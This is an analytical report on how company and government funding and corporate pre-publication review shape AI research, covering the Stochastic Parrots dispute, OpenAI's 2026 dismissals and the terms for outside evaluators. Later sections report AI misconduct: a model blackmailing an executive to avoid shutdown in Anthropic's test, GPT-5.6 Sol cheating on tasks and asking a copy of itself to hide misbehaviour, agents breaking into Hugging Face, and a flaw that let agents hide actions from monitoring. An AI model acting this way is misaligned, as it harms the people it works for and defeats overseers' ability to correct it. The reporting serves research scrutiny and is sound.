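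Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that research involving Meta has used stricter statistical tests for harms than for benefits. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers used a looser 10% limit in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. When Meta worked with academics on possible harms around the 2020 US election, the teams used a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes examined. A 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform passed the ordinary test (p = 0.015) but failed the corrected one (0.076), so it counted as no effect. The correction itself is good practice when a study examines many outcomes.

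Outside researchers also depend on companies for access to the systems they study. Few academics can afford to train the most capable kind of model, and they need the owner's permission to experiment on a live product. Sometimes they can't find out why a product failed. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, as Casper and colleagues complain. A company can benefit from this control over access without banning its critics, simply by sharing data a little more readily with people it already knows and likes.

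Researchers who expect to reapply for funding next year may drop an awkward project before they write it down. Nobody needs to threaten them once a funder has withdrawn money over something similar. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) gives an example from the University of Toronto, where Imperial Tobacco had regularly supported a law conference. The company withdrew the money after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

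### Computer scientists' ties to technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties between academic computer scientists and technology companies. They listed 267 tenure-track professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, then searched websites and CVs for evidence that any of 14 companies had given them research awards, supported their graduate or postdoctoral work, or employed them, including as interns or consultants. The count is dated because it covers publications only up to April 2020, before Anthropic existed and more than two years before ChatGPT.

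Of the 149 professors whose research funding could be established, 77 (52%) had received an award or grant from one of the companies. Of 148 professors, 125 (84%) had a tie of some kind to the companies, as did 32 of the 33 who had published on AI ethics or fairness.

These percentages come from four unusually rich and well-connected universities, but people sometimes quote them as if they described the whole profession. Casper and colleagues, for example, reprint the chart and say the large majority of computer science faculty have had such money or jobs. Abdalla and Abdalla also couldn't classify 119 of the 267 professors on the broader measure, so the true share at these four universities could be anywhere from 47%, if none of the 119 had ties, to 91%, if all did. The 84% is probably too high, because one award listed online was enough for a "yes" while a "no" required a fairly complete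 CV.

Abdalla and Abdalla see a parallel in motive and method between the tobacco industry's research funding and technology companies' spending on AI ethics after public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, the tobacco companies promised to support independent research. By 1986, their research council said it had spent more than $130 million and paid for nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco, and the lawyers who often controlled the money refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

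Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to tobacco companies, but they don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their internal files, and no similar set of documents exists for AI funding to support such a claim. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They argue that money and long exposure to a company's way of thinking can influence well-meaning people. This is plausible, but counting researchers' financial ties to companies doesn't test it.

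Casper and colleagues argue from this history that if the evidence leans towards benefits, a government that waits for strong evidence of harm will neglect some risks, so its first rules should make companies produce better evidence. They note that a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy didn't disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. They also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, whose authors valued performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. This second finding suggests another explanation for a lack of research questioning deployment, since researchers who mostly care about making systems work would produce little of it even without company funding.

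In a newer study, Gnewuch and Ruas counted only money that authors acknowledged for a particular paper, so an old internship doesn't matter. They covered 49,811 papers from 1998 to 2022, but none from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because their database didn't include it. They classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit, so the category includes many firms outside Big Tech. The company-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, perhaps because companies began releasing more work on their own websites or as preprints.

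Company-funded papers have a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for those with no declared funder. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are less reliable because they match each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. That ratio tends to fall as a group grows, and the company-funded group is by far the smallest. The correlation between funding and citations is 0.133, so funding explains less than 2% of the variation between individual papers, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas give.

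The study's full title also mentions "greater insularity" and "larger recency bias", but both effects are small. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than average, and this excess is larger for the other two groups. Company-funded papers cite work that is 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than the 5.03-year average for papers without declared funding.

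Wider readership would matter if company-funded papers reached different conclusions, but neither study looked at conclusions. We can't tell from these counts whether a professor with a Google grant is more willing to release a medical chatbot than an equally able colleague without such a grant.

### How medicine tests for a funding effect

A funding effect occurs when sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do. To test for one, researchers collect many studies of similar questions, record who paid for each, judge whether each favours the sponsor's product, and compare the rates. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this works in medicine because most clinical trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine.

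The standard summary is Cochrane's 2017 *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which draws on 75 papers comparing sponsored and independent studies of drugs and medical devices. A risk ratio of 1 means that the two kinds of study produced a given result equally often.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against independent | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
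| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The result for harms is inconclusive, since the interval runs from far fewer favourable results to almost three times as many. This is unfortunate, because research questioning deployment is often mainly about harm.

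The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials only when they already expect a drug to work. That could account for the better results, but it doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

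*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* later found a similar pattern in a narrower comparison. It reported that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry money with other sources. Every trial in this comparison had some industry money, so it doesn't show what independent trials would have found.

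The effect isn't universal. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Looking only at the size of the benefit would suggest that industry money made research more cautious.

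### Social media research

Social media research is closer to AI research than medical research is, since the companies own the data and some also build AI models. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff within each journal's disclosure period (three to five years). They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of all the articles disclosed any industry tie.

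Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the company support, measured in years. But authors who published often in these journals nearly always had ties, as did 34% of the academic editors and about 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues combine these figures to estimate that only one article in five had no author, editor or reviewer with company ties. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named. The count of authors' ties could easily be too low, because public records revealed only 14% of the company funding that editors listed on their own CVs.

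The finding on topics is the most relevant to AI. If companies had no effect on topics, the share of articles with ties to them should have been about the same in every part of the field. It was similar in three of the five parts, but unusually high in research on why people share misinformation and unusually low in research on how platforms work. Platform research is more likely to show that a product's design causes harm. Companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour, or they may have supported people who were already studying it. Either would affect what gets published, but the data can't separate the two.

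Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't test whether articles with industry ties reached more favorable findings for companies than independent articles on the same topic. Research on social media therefore provides evidence that the two groups of articles differ in topic, but none yet of a funding effect in Cochrane's sense.

### What would have to be true for AI

The medical results would carry over to AI research only if its sponsors had a similar stake in the answer and similar control over the study. A drug company running a trial of its own product has a great deal of both. A professor who once had free computing time from Google and now tests a rival's chatbot is in a very different position. A company's evaluation of its own model is much closer to the drug trial.

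Researchers could test for the effect directly by collecting trials of chatbots in medicine or teaching, hiding the funding statements, and asking independent readers whether each paper supported releasing the product. They would then compare the company-funded papers with the rest. To detect a difference as large as the one in drug trials (60% against 76%), they would need around 130 papers in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. They would also need honest disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties in 42% of the social media research articles that declared no competing interests. If as many of the "independent" chatbot papers had hidden ties, the measured difference between the groups would be smaller than the real one.

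A test like this would be much harder for slowdown research because there are too few papers, and a draft treaty doesn't evaluate a sponsor's product. The medical evidence gives some reason to expect a company to avoid paying for work that argues against its business, but a funding effect in studies of existing products wouldn't prove that funding also affects which topics get studied.

### The case for company money

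Companies can pay for things that most universities can't. Meta created PyTorch, a free software library that researchers everywhere, including critics of Meta, use to build AI models. Companies can also let academics study their products with real users. A ban on company support would stop some studies that might produce evidence against deployment, because nobody else has the data.

Supporters also say that company money makes researchers more productive. The citation figures are consistent with this, but companies may simply choose people who were already successful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that research articles about social media attracted about twice as much attention when they had industry ties, but couldn't tell whether this was due to better data, publicity or the researchers themselves.

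Company money can also pay for criticism, especially of competitors. Google once dismissed a watchdog group's work because its rival Oracle had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla quote this dismissal, in which Google accepted their point that a funder's interests matter. The example also suggests that company money won't always favour deployment. An AI company might fund a study showing that a competitor's model was unsafe, though it would have less reason to fund one showing that all such models were.

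The strongest argument for company support is that it gives researchers access to company systems, but companies could provide that access without funding the research. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that would make companies open their systems to academics with no ties to them, who could then study a product without needing its owner's goodwill.

### US government priorities since 2025

Public money avoids a company's conflict of interest, but governments also have preferences about what research to fund. On 18 April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university science, announced new priorities. AI remained a priority, but NSF would no longer support research with the goal of combating misinformation in ways that could limit Americans' free speech. NSF (2025) said it was also ending existing grants that didn't fit its priorities, including grants on misinformation,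 environmental justice, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants in the first week of cuts, according to a union list described by AIP's FYI, a science policy news service. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that the total had passed 1,700 by late May. By November it was nearly 2,000, of which NSF had reinstated 420, according to The Guardian (2025), which used figures from the tracking project Grant Witness. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) listed $693 million that NSF had awarded but would no longer pay out. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* put the combined total for NSF and the National Institutes of Health at more than 3,800 grants ended or frozen, with about $3 billion unspent.

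Most of this had little to do with AI. About 800 of the NSF grants on the May list were for science education and nearly 300 were for the social sciences. The totals don't list grants on AI fairness or AI-generated misinformation separately, so research questioning deployment could have lost anywhere from a few grants to a few hundred.

The cuts are nevertheless unusually good evidence of a biased filter. NSF said that ending a grant for not fitting its priorities was not an allegation of wrongdoing by the researcher, so quality wasn't the reason. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges held that NSF and two other agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by choosing grants to end because of the DEI or environmental justice views the grants seemed to express. The judges kept in place an order restoring those grants.

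The ruling is preliminary and covers only researchers at the University of California. The judges also reversed the part of the order that protected people who had received a form letter with no specific explanation, because those claims were essentially about contracts, which the lower court probably had no power to hear. They didn't decide whether the cuts were reasonable.

None of the announced changes mentions research on slowing AI. They are more likely to affect research on whether a hiring system discriminates or a chatbot spreads false claims. NSF says it has no list of forbidden words, but cautious applicants may still avoid certain subjects. Science News found that NIH had cut off a grant to study immune cells in the retina. The grant's description mentioned the cells' "diversity", but nobody has established that the word was the reason.

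In early 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent new terms to the outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. The terms dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted and asked for work on "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

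In May 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its research consortium, which had begun with more than 280 organisations, and told it to promote American AI. Some of the earlier work will continue. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security, and another group will study misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models, though to help intelligence analysts. The consortium organises collaboration rather than awarding grants, so these changes are better evidence of the government's interests than of how much money researchers lost.

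### Public money in the UK and Europe

The UK made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025). But it still funded research on severe risks. The institute's Alignment Project began that July with £15 million from governments, companies and charities for work on keeping advanced AI under human control. Drafting a treaty or running a trial of medical chatbots would not obviously qualify for this money.

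Elsewhere in Europe, researchers can apply to general science funders. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme was the most common funder in the papers and citations that Gnewuch and Ruas traced, followed by Britain's engineering research council and the German Research Foundation. None accounted for more than 3% of the total. A policy change at one agency should therefore do limited damage to the field, though it could be serious for researchers who can apply only in their own country.

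### How reviewers score unfamiliar proposals

Reviewers may also mark down unusual work even when no government or company tells them to. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real medical grant competition. They randomly assigned proposals to expert reviewers, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

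Slowdown research is new to most grant panels, so reviewers could mark it down for being novel even if they were all neutral about a pause. They could do the same to an unusual proposal for making AI more capable, so a low score for a slowdown proposal wouldn't prove that they disliked its conclusion. Unfamiliarity might also help slowdown proposals a little, since machine learning experts may be harsher on a familiar kind of experiment, whose flaws they know well, than on a draft treaty.

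## Company approval of staff research before release

Researchers at an AI company don't have to apply for grants, but they need their employer's permission to publish. Large companies in most industries have a similar rule, if only to protect patents and customers' data. AI companies say little publicly about how they apply theirs, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents and former employees.

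### How a draft gets approved

Google's procedure is the best documented, because of a dispute in 2020. Authors submitted drafts through an internal system, and colleagues checked them for trade secrets and other problems. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that reviewers needed two weeks and could include social scientists, ethicists, and advisers on policy, privacy and human rights.

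In 2020 Google added another round of review for papers on "sensitive topics". *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Reuters, 2020) describes internal documents instructing authors to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis and software that sorts people by race, gender or politics. Google's stated reason, on an internal page, was that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Even a complete list of rejected papers would omit projects that authors dropped after this consultation.

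Company reviewers may ask authors to cut confidential details, remove product names, change the wording, wait some months, take the company's name off the paper or withdraw it. An author who disagrees can revise the draft or appeal to a more senior manager. An author who publishes without permission risks dismissal, and one who resigns to write about the subject elsewhere normally loses access to the company's data. In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Such protection would help someone report a danger, but it wouldn't give an author the right to publish a paper.

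### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, discusses the energy that ever larger language models use, the prejudices they absorb from huge collections of web text, and the risk that readers will mistake their fluent output for understanding. Bender was a professor at the University of Washington, and Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

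Someone at Google approved the draft in October 2020, and Gebru and her co-authors submitted it to a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In November a Google executive told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google staff. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what exactly they had said, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says Google fired her.

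Dean said that the authors had given the reviewers one day instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Some Google researchers found this hard to believe. Nicolas Le Roux, who worked in the company's Montreal office, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

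Reviewers for the FAccT conference accepted "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," and it appeared in March 2021. The case is unusually informative because Google and the outside reviewers judged the same paper at about the same time, and only Google objected to publishing it. Google could still say that it holds papers to a higher standard than the conference does, and the complaint about missing references from Jeff Dean, its head of AI, may have been fair. But gaps in a literature review are easy to fix, and Timnit Gebru, a co-author, said that Google hadn't given her the chance to discuss changes.

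"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published anyway, but according to its acknowledgements, some of its seven authors had to remove their names because of their employer. Margaret Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google dismissed her in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Reuters also found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to show its technology in a bad light. One was a study on recommendation software, the kind that picks the next video on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. They then removed all references to Google products.

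Reuters reported in February 2021 that Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had complained about lawyers' edits to a paper on how language models can reveal private data from their training text. He wrote in an email that the lawyers had wanted "concerns" changed to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google said it had no objection to the topic, and that its lawyers had edited the paper because it used some legal terms inaccurately. That wouldn't explain the change to "concerns", which isn't a legal term.

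Google softened these two papers but let both be published. Neither proposed a slowdown. "Stochastic Parrots" comes closer, since it asks whether language models can be too big and urges researchers to weigh the costs before building one. It calls for the field to change direction, but not to halt.

### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that it had become harder to publish research at Google DeepMind. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

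One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. The same person said DeepMind had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. DeepMind replied that it was committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Someone close to the company said it didn't block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the developer time to fix the problem.

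If the employee is right, DeepMind withheld one paper that would have embarrassed Google and another that would have embarrassed a competitor, so it wasn't only suppressing bad news about itself. The six-month wait probably falls mostly on papers about making models better, since rivals could copy those. The new rules may therefore have delayed more research that helps AI development than research that questions it. The Financial Times didn't describe any paper about slowing AI development.

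### OpenAI's economic and policy research

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to a paper by Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who also worked at the think tank CSET, because he thought it criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. This was the best-known complaint of its kind before ChatGPT's economic effects became a public issue. The paper noted that Anthropic had held back its chatbot to avoid adding to the excitement about AI, and it is one of the few papers in these disputes that said anything good about going slower. CSET had already published it when Altman complained, and OpenAI had no power to stop it.

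Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team and reassigning its members. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications, from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He didn't name any paper that OpenAI had refused to approve. He said some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. Those concessions make his complaint more credible, though it is milder than some retellings suggest.

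In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* says four people told WIRED that at least two members of the economic research team had left over this. One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. He wrote in his farewell message that the team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

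Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on "hard subjects". He wrote that people expected OpenAI to take responsibility for the results of AI because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied both benefits and disruptions.

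Kwon's argument would be a bad rule for deciding what to publish, though it reasonably describes what a company owes the public. An economist who finds that a product will eliminate jobs may not know what to do about it. If OpenAI expects a solution in the same paper, bad news will take longer to release than good news, even if nobody intends to hide it. The team's reporting line adds to the doubt. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is best known for managing political crises.

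However, the public evidence is limited to a farewell message, a memo and mostly anonymous sources, none of which identifies a finished paper that OpenAI withheld. The research would have been about AI's effects on work, so it could count against deployment on the planned terms, but it wasn't about slowdowns. Other companies don't all share OpenAI's preferences, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could eliminate much white-collar work.

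### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The background is a disagreement about how future models should reason. Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and researchers read it to catch bad behaviour. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed newer designs that could reason for longer while writing less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar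 proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

Korbak was meanwhile helping METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Greenblatt also worked on that investigation, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

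On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt, and asked to see the researchers' phones. They found that some of the Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

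OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a statement on 9 October that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI hasn't said what information it thinks the researchers shared.

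The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the email almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. In a post quoted by the Associated Press (2026), Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

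Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. It would help to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who had used Signal with outside researchers, but only OpenAI can check that. The timing is also ambiguous. All three had openly criticised AI companies, and The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post from 10 September in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. OpenAI kept him for about three more weeks, which it might not have done if it had found the post intolerable. But if OpenAI wanted to get rid of its critics, it could have waited for a better reason.

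In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired safety staff Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comments. In both this case and the later one, it was unclear what staff could tell outside experts, and clearer written rules would have made either case easier to judge.

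OpenAI didn't reject a paper by any of the three in 2026, so their dismissals aren't a case of research failing company approval. The dismissals do have some connection with slowdowns. Balesni's proposal would limit development by asking companies to give up a type of model that might be more powerful, and Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI down. But Altman had also endorsed slower progress by then, and OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that the whole industry should keep models' reasoning visible. It is hard to argue that OpenAI punished the researchers for a goal its leaders had just publicly supported, though supporting a goal is much easier than accepting a binding limit.

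The dismissals could still reduce research of this kind. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for its decision. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same, so their safest course is to avoid awkward subjects and outside collaborators.

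### What outside evaluators may report

Companies also let outside organisations test their models, often before release. Because the testers see confidential material, they usually sign agreements about what they can publish. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers need its approval to publish work done before a model's release, but not work done afterwards. It also said that it has the final say on what goes into its own safety report. OpenAI therefore has the most control over the results that could stop or delay a release.

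When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the report as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same condition for a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

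Lucas Sato of METR said that, for the earlier test of GPT-5, METR had removed from the public version details of a checklist on OpenAI's safety assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. This is good evidence that the review was mild on that occasion, but we can't infer from it what OpenAI would do with a report that argued against releasing a model.

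The terms have changed with almost every project. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a later report by METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. In November, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, announced a four-month project inside OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the project's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

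| Work | What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | What readers learn about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Anything based on private information | METR says that its conclusions didn't change |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Information that OpenAI chose to redact | METR says that it noted every important cut |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, October 2026 | Most of a 61-page report, since only a broad summary is public, and sensitive details in the summary | Nothing, because the evaluators can't disclose the redactions |
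| Apollo Research, agreed in November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are the best of the four for readers, but Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but not what it was. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to freely, though Apollo can ask for others.

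Three other organisations began similar projects at OpenAI that month. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent checking OpenAI's own safety tests. thezvi notes that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish.

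Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors can't read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these projects, for which no standards exist yet. The three dismissed researchers called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was even harsher, though Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

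These reports count as research questioning deployment, which here includes letting a model work unsupervised inside the company. None of them is about whether to slow AI development.

### Ordinary reasons to hold a paper back

Companies have legitimate reasons to stop or change a paper, though some of these reasons still fail the test of equal treatment.

Protecting trade secrets is mostly a neutral reason to restrict publication, since a company would want to hide a new training method whether it made a model safer or more dangerous. Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October but still told its staff not to share model designs, which supports OpenAI's side of the argument. But secrecy can't explain why a company would ask for a more positive tone, because the tone of a sentence can change without changing the facts it reveals.

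Security is a good reason to delay publication until the problem is fixed. METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitoring system. Publishing the details immediately might have helped an attacker or a badly behaved agent. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws in its working safeguards, although the evaluators haven't checked. Security no longer justifies delay once a flaw is fixed, so there must be another explanation if a paper stays secret for a year.

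Screening staff papers for legal risk biases what a company releases, even if the lawyer is just doing an ordinary job and has no opinion about AI. California sued OpenAI in November and cited 80 incidents in which it says the company lost control of its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawyer would have good reason to worry about a staff paper that described another such incident, but not about one on how much time ChatGPT saves.

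Of the reasons a company might give for blocking a paper, quality is the hardest to assess from outside. Companies do produce weak papers, and a reviewer who stops one helps the author. But reviewers may demand more from a critical paper because they know reporters will read it. Google may have been right that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper was missing references, and may also have let similar gaps pass in friendlier papers. Finding out would require comparing the review comments on both kinds of paper.

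### Damaging findings that companies did publish

Companies also release results that make their own products look bad. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed leading models in a fictional office where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, its own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him 96% of the time. Anthropic could have kept this result private, though it had designed the test to leave the model few other options and found similar behaviour in competitors' models.

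OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published what they found. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned than one of its own Claude models, according to VentureBeat. DeepMind allegedly stopped a similar kind of comparison, so companies evidently differ in how they handle such findings.

OpenAI allowed METR to publish that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Apollo and OpenAI jointly reported that, as one kind of training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for.

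These examples rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that AI companies publish nothing that hurts them. They are weaker evidence about whether companies would publish research that argues against releasing a model. METR criticised GPT-5.6 Sol in its report, but concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and treated the visible misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect worse. Findings like these usually lead to more safety work, which the companies want to do anyway, and can make a company look responsible. A study showing that a profitable product should be withdrawn, or a staff paper supporting a binding pause, would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to publish.

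### Why the known cases can't give a rate

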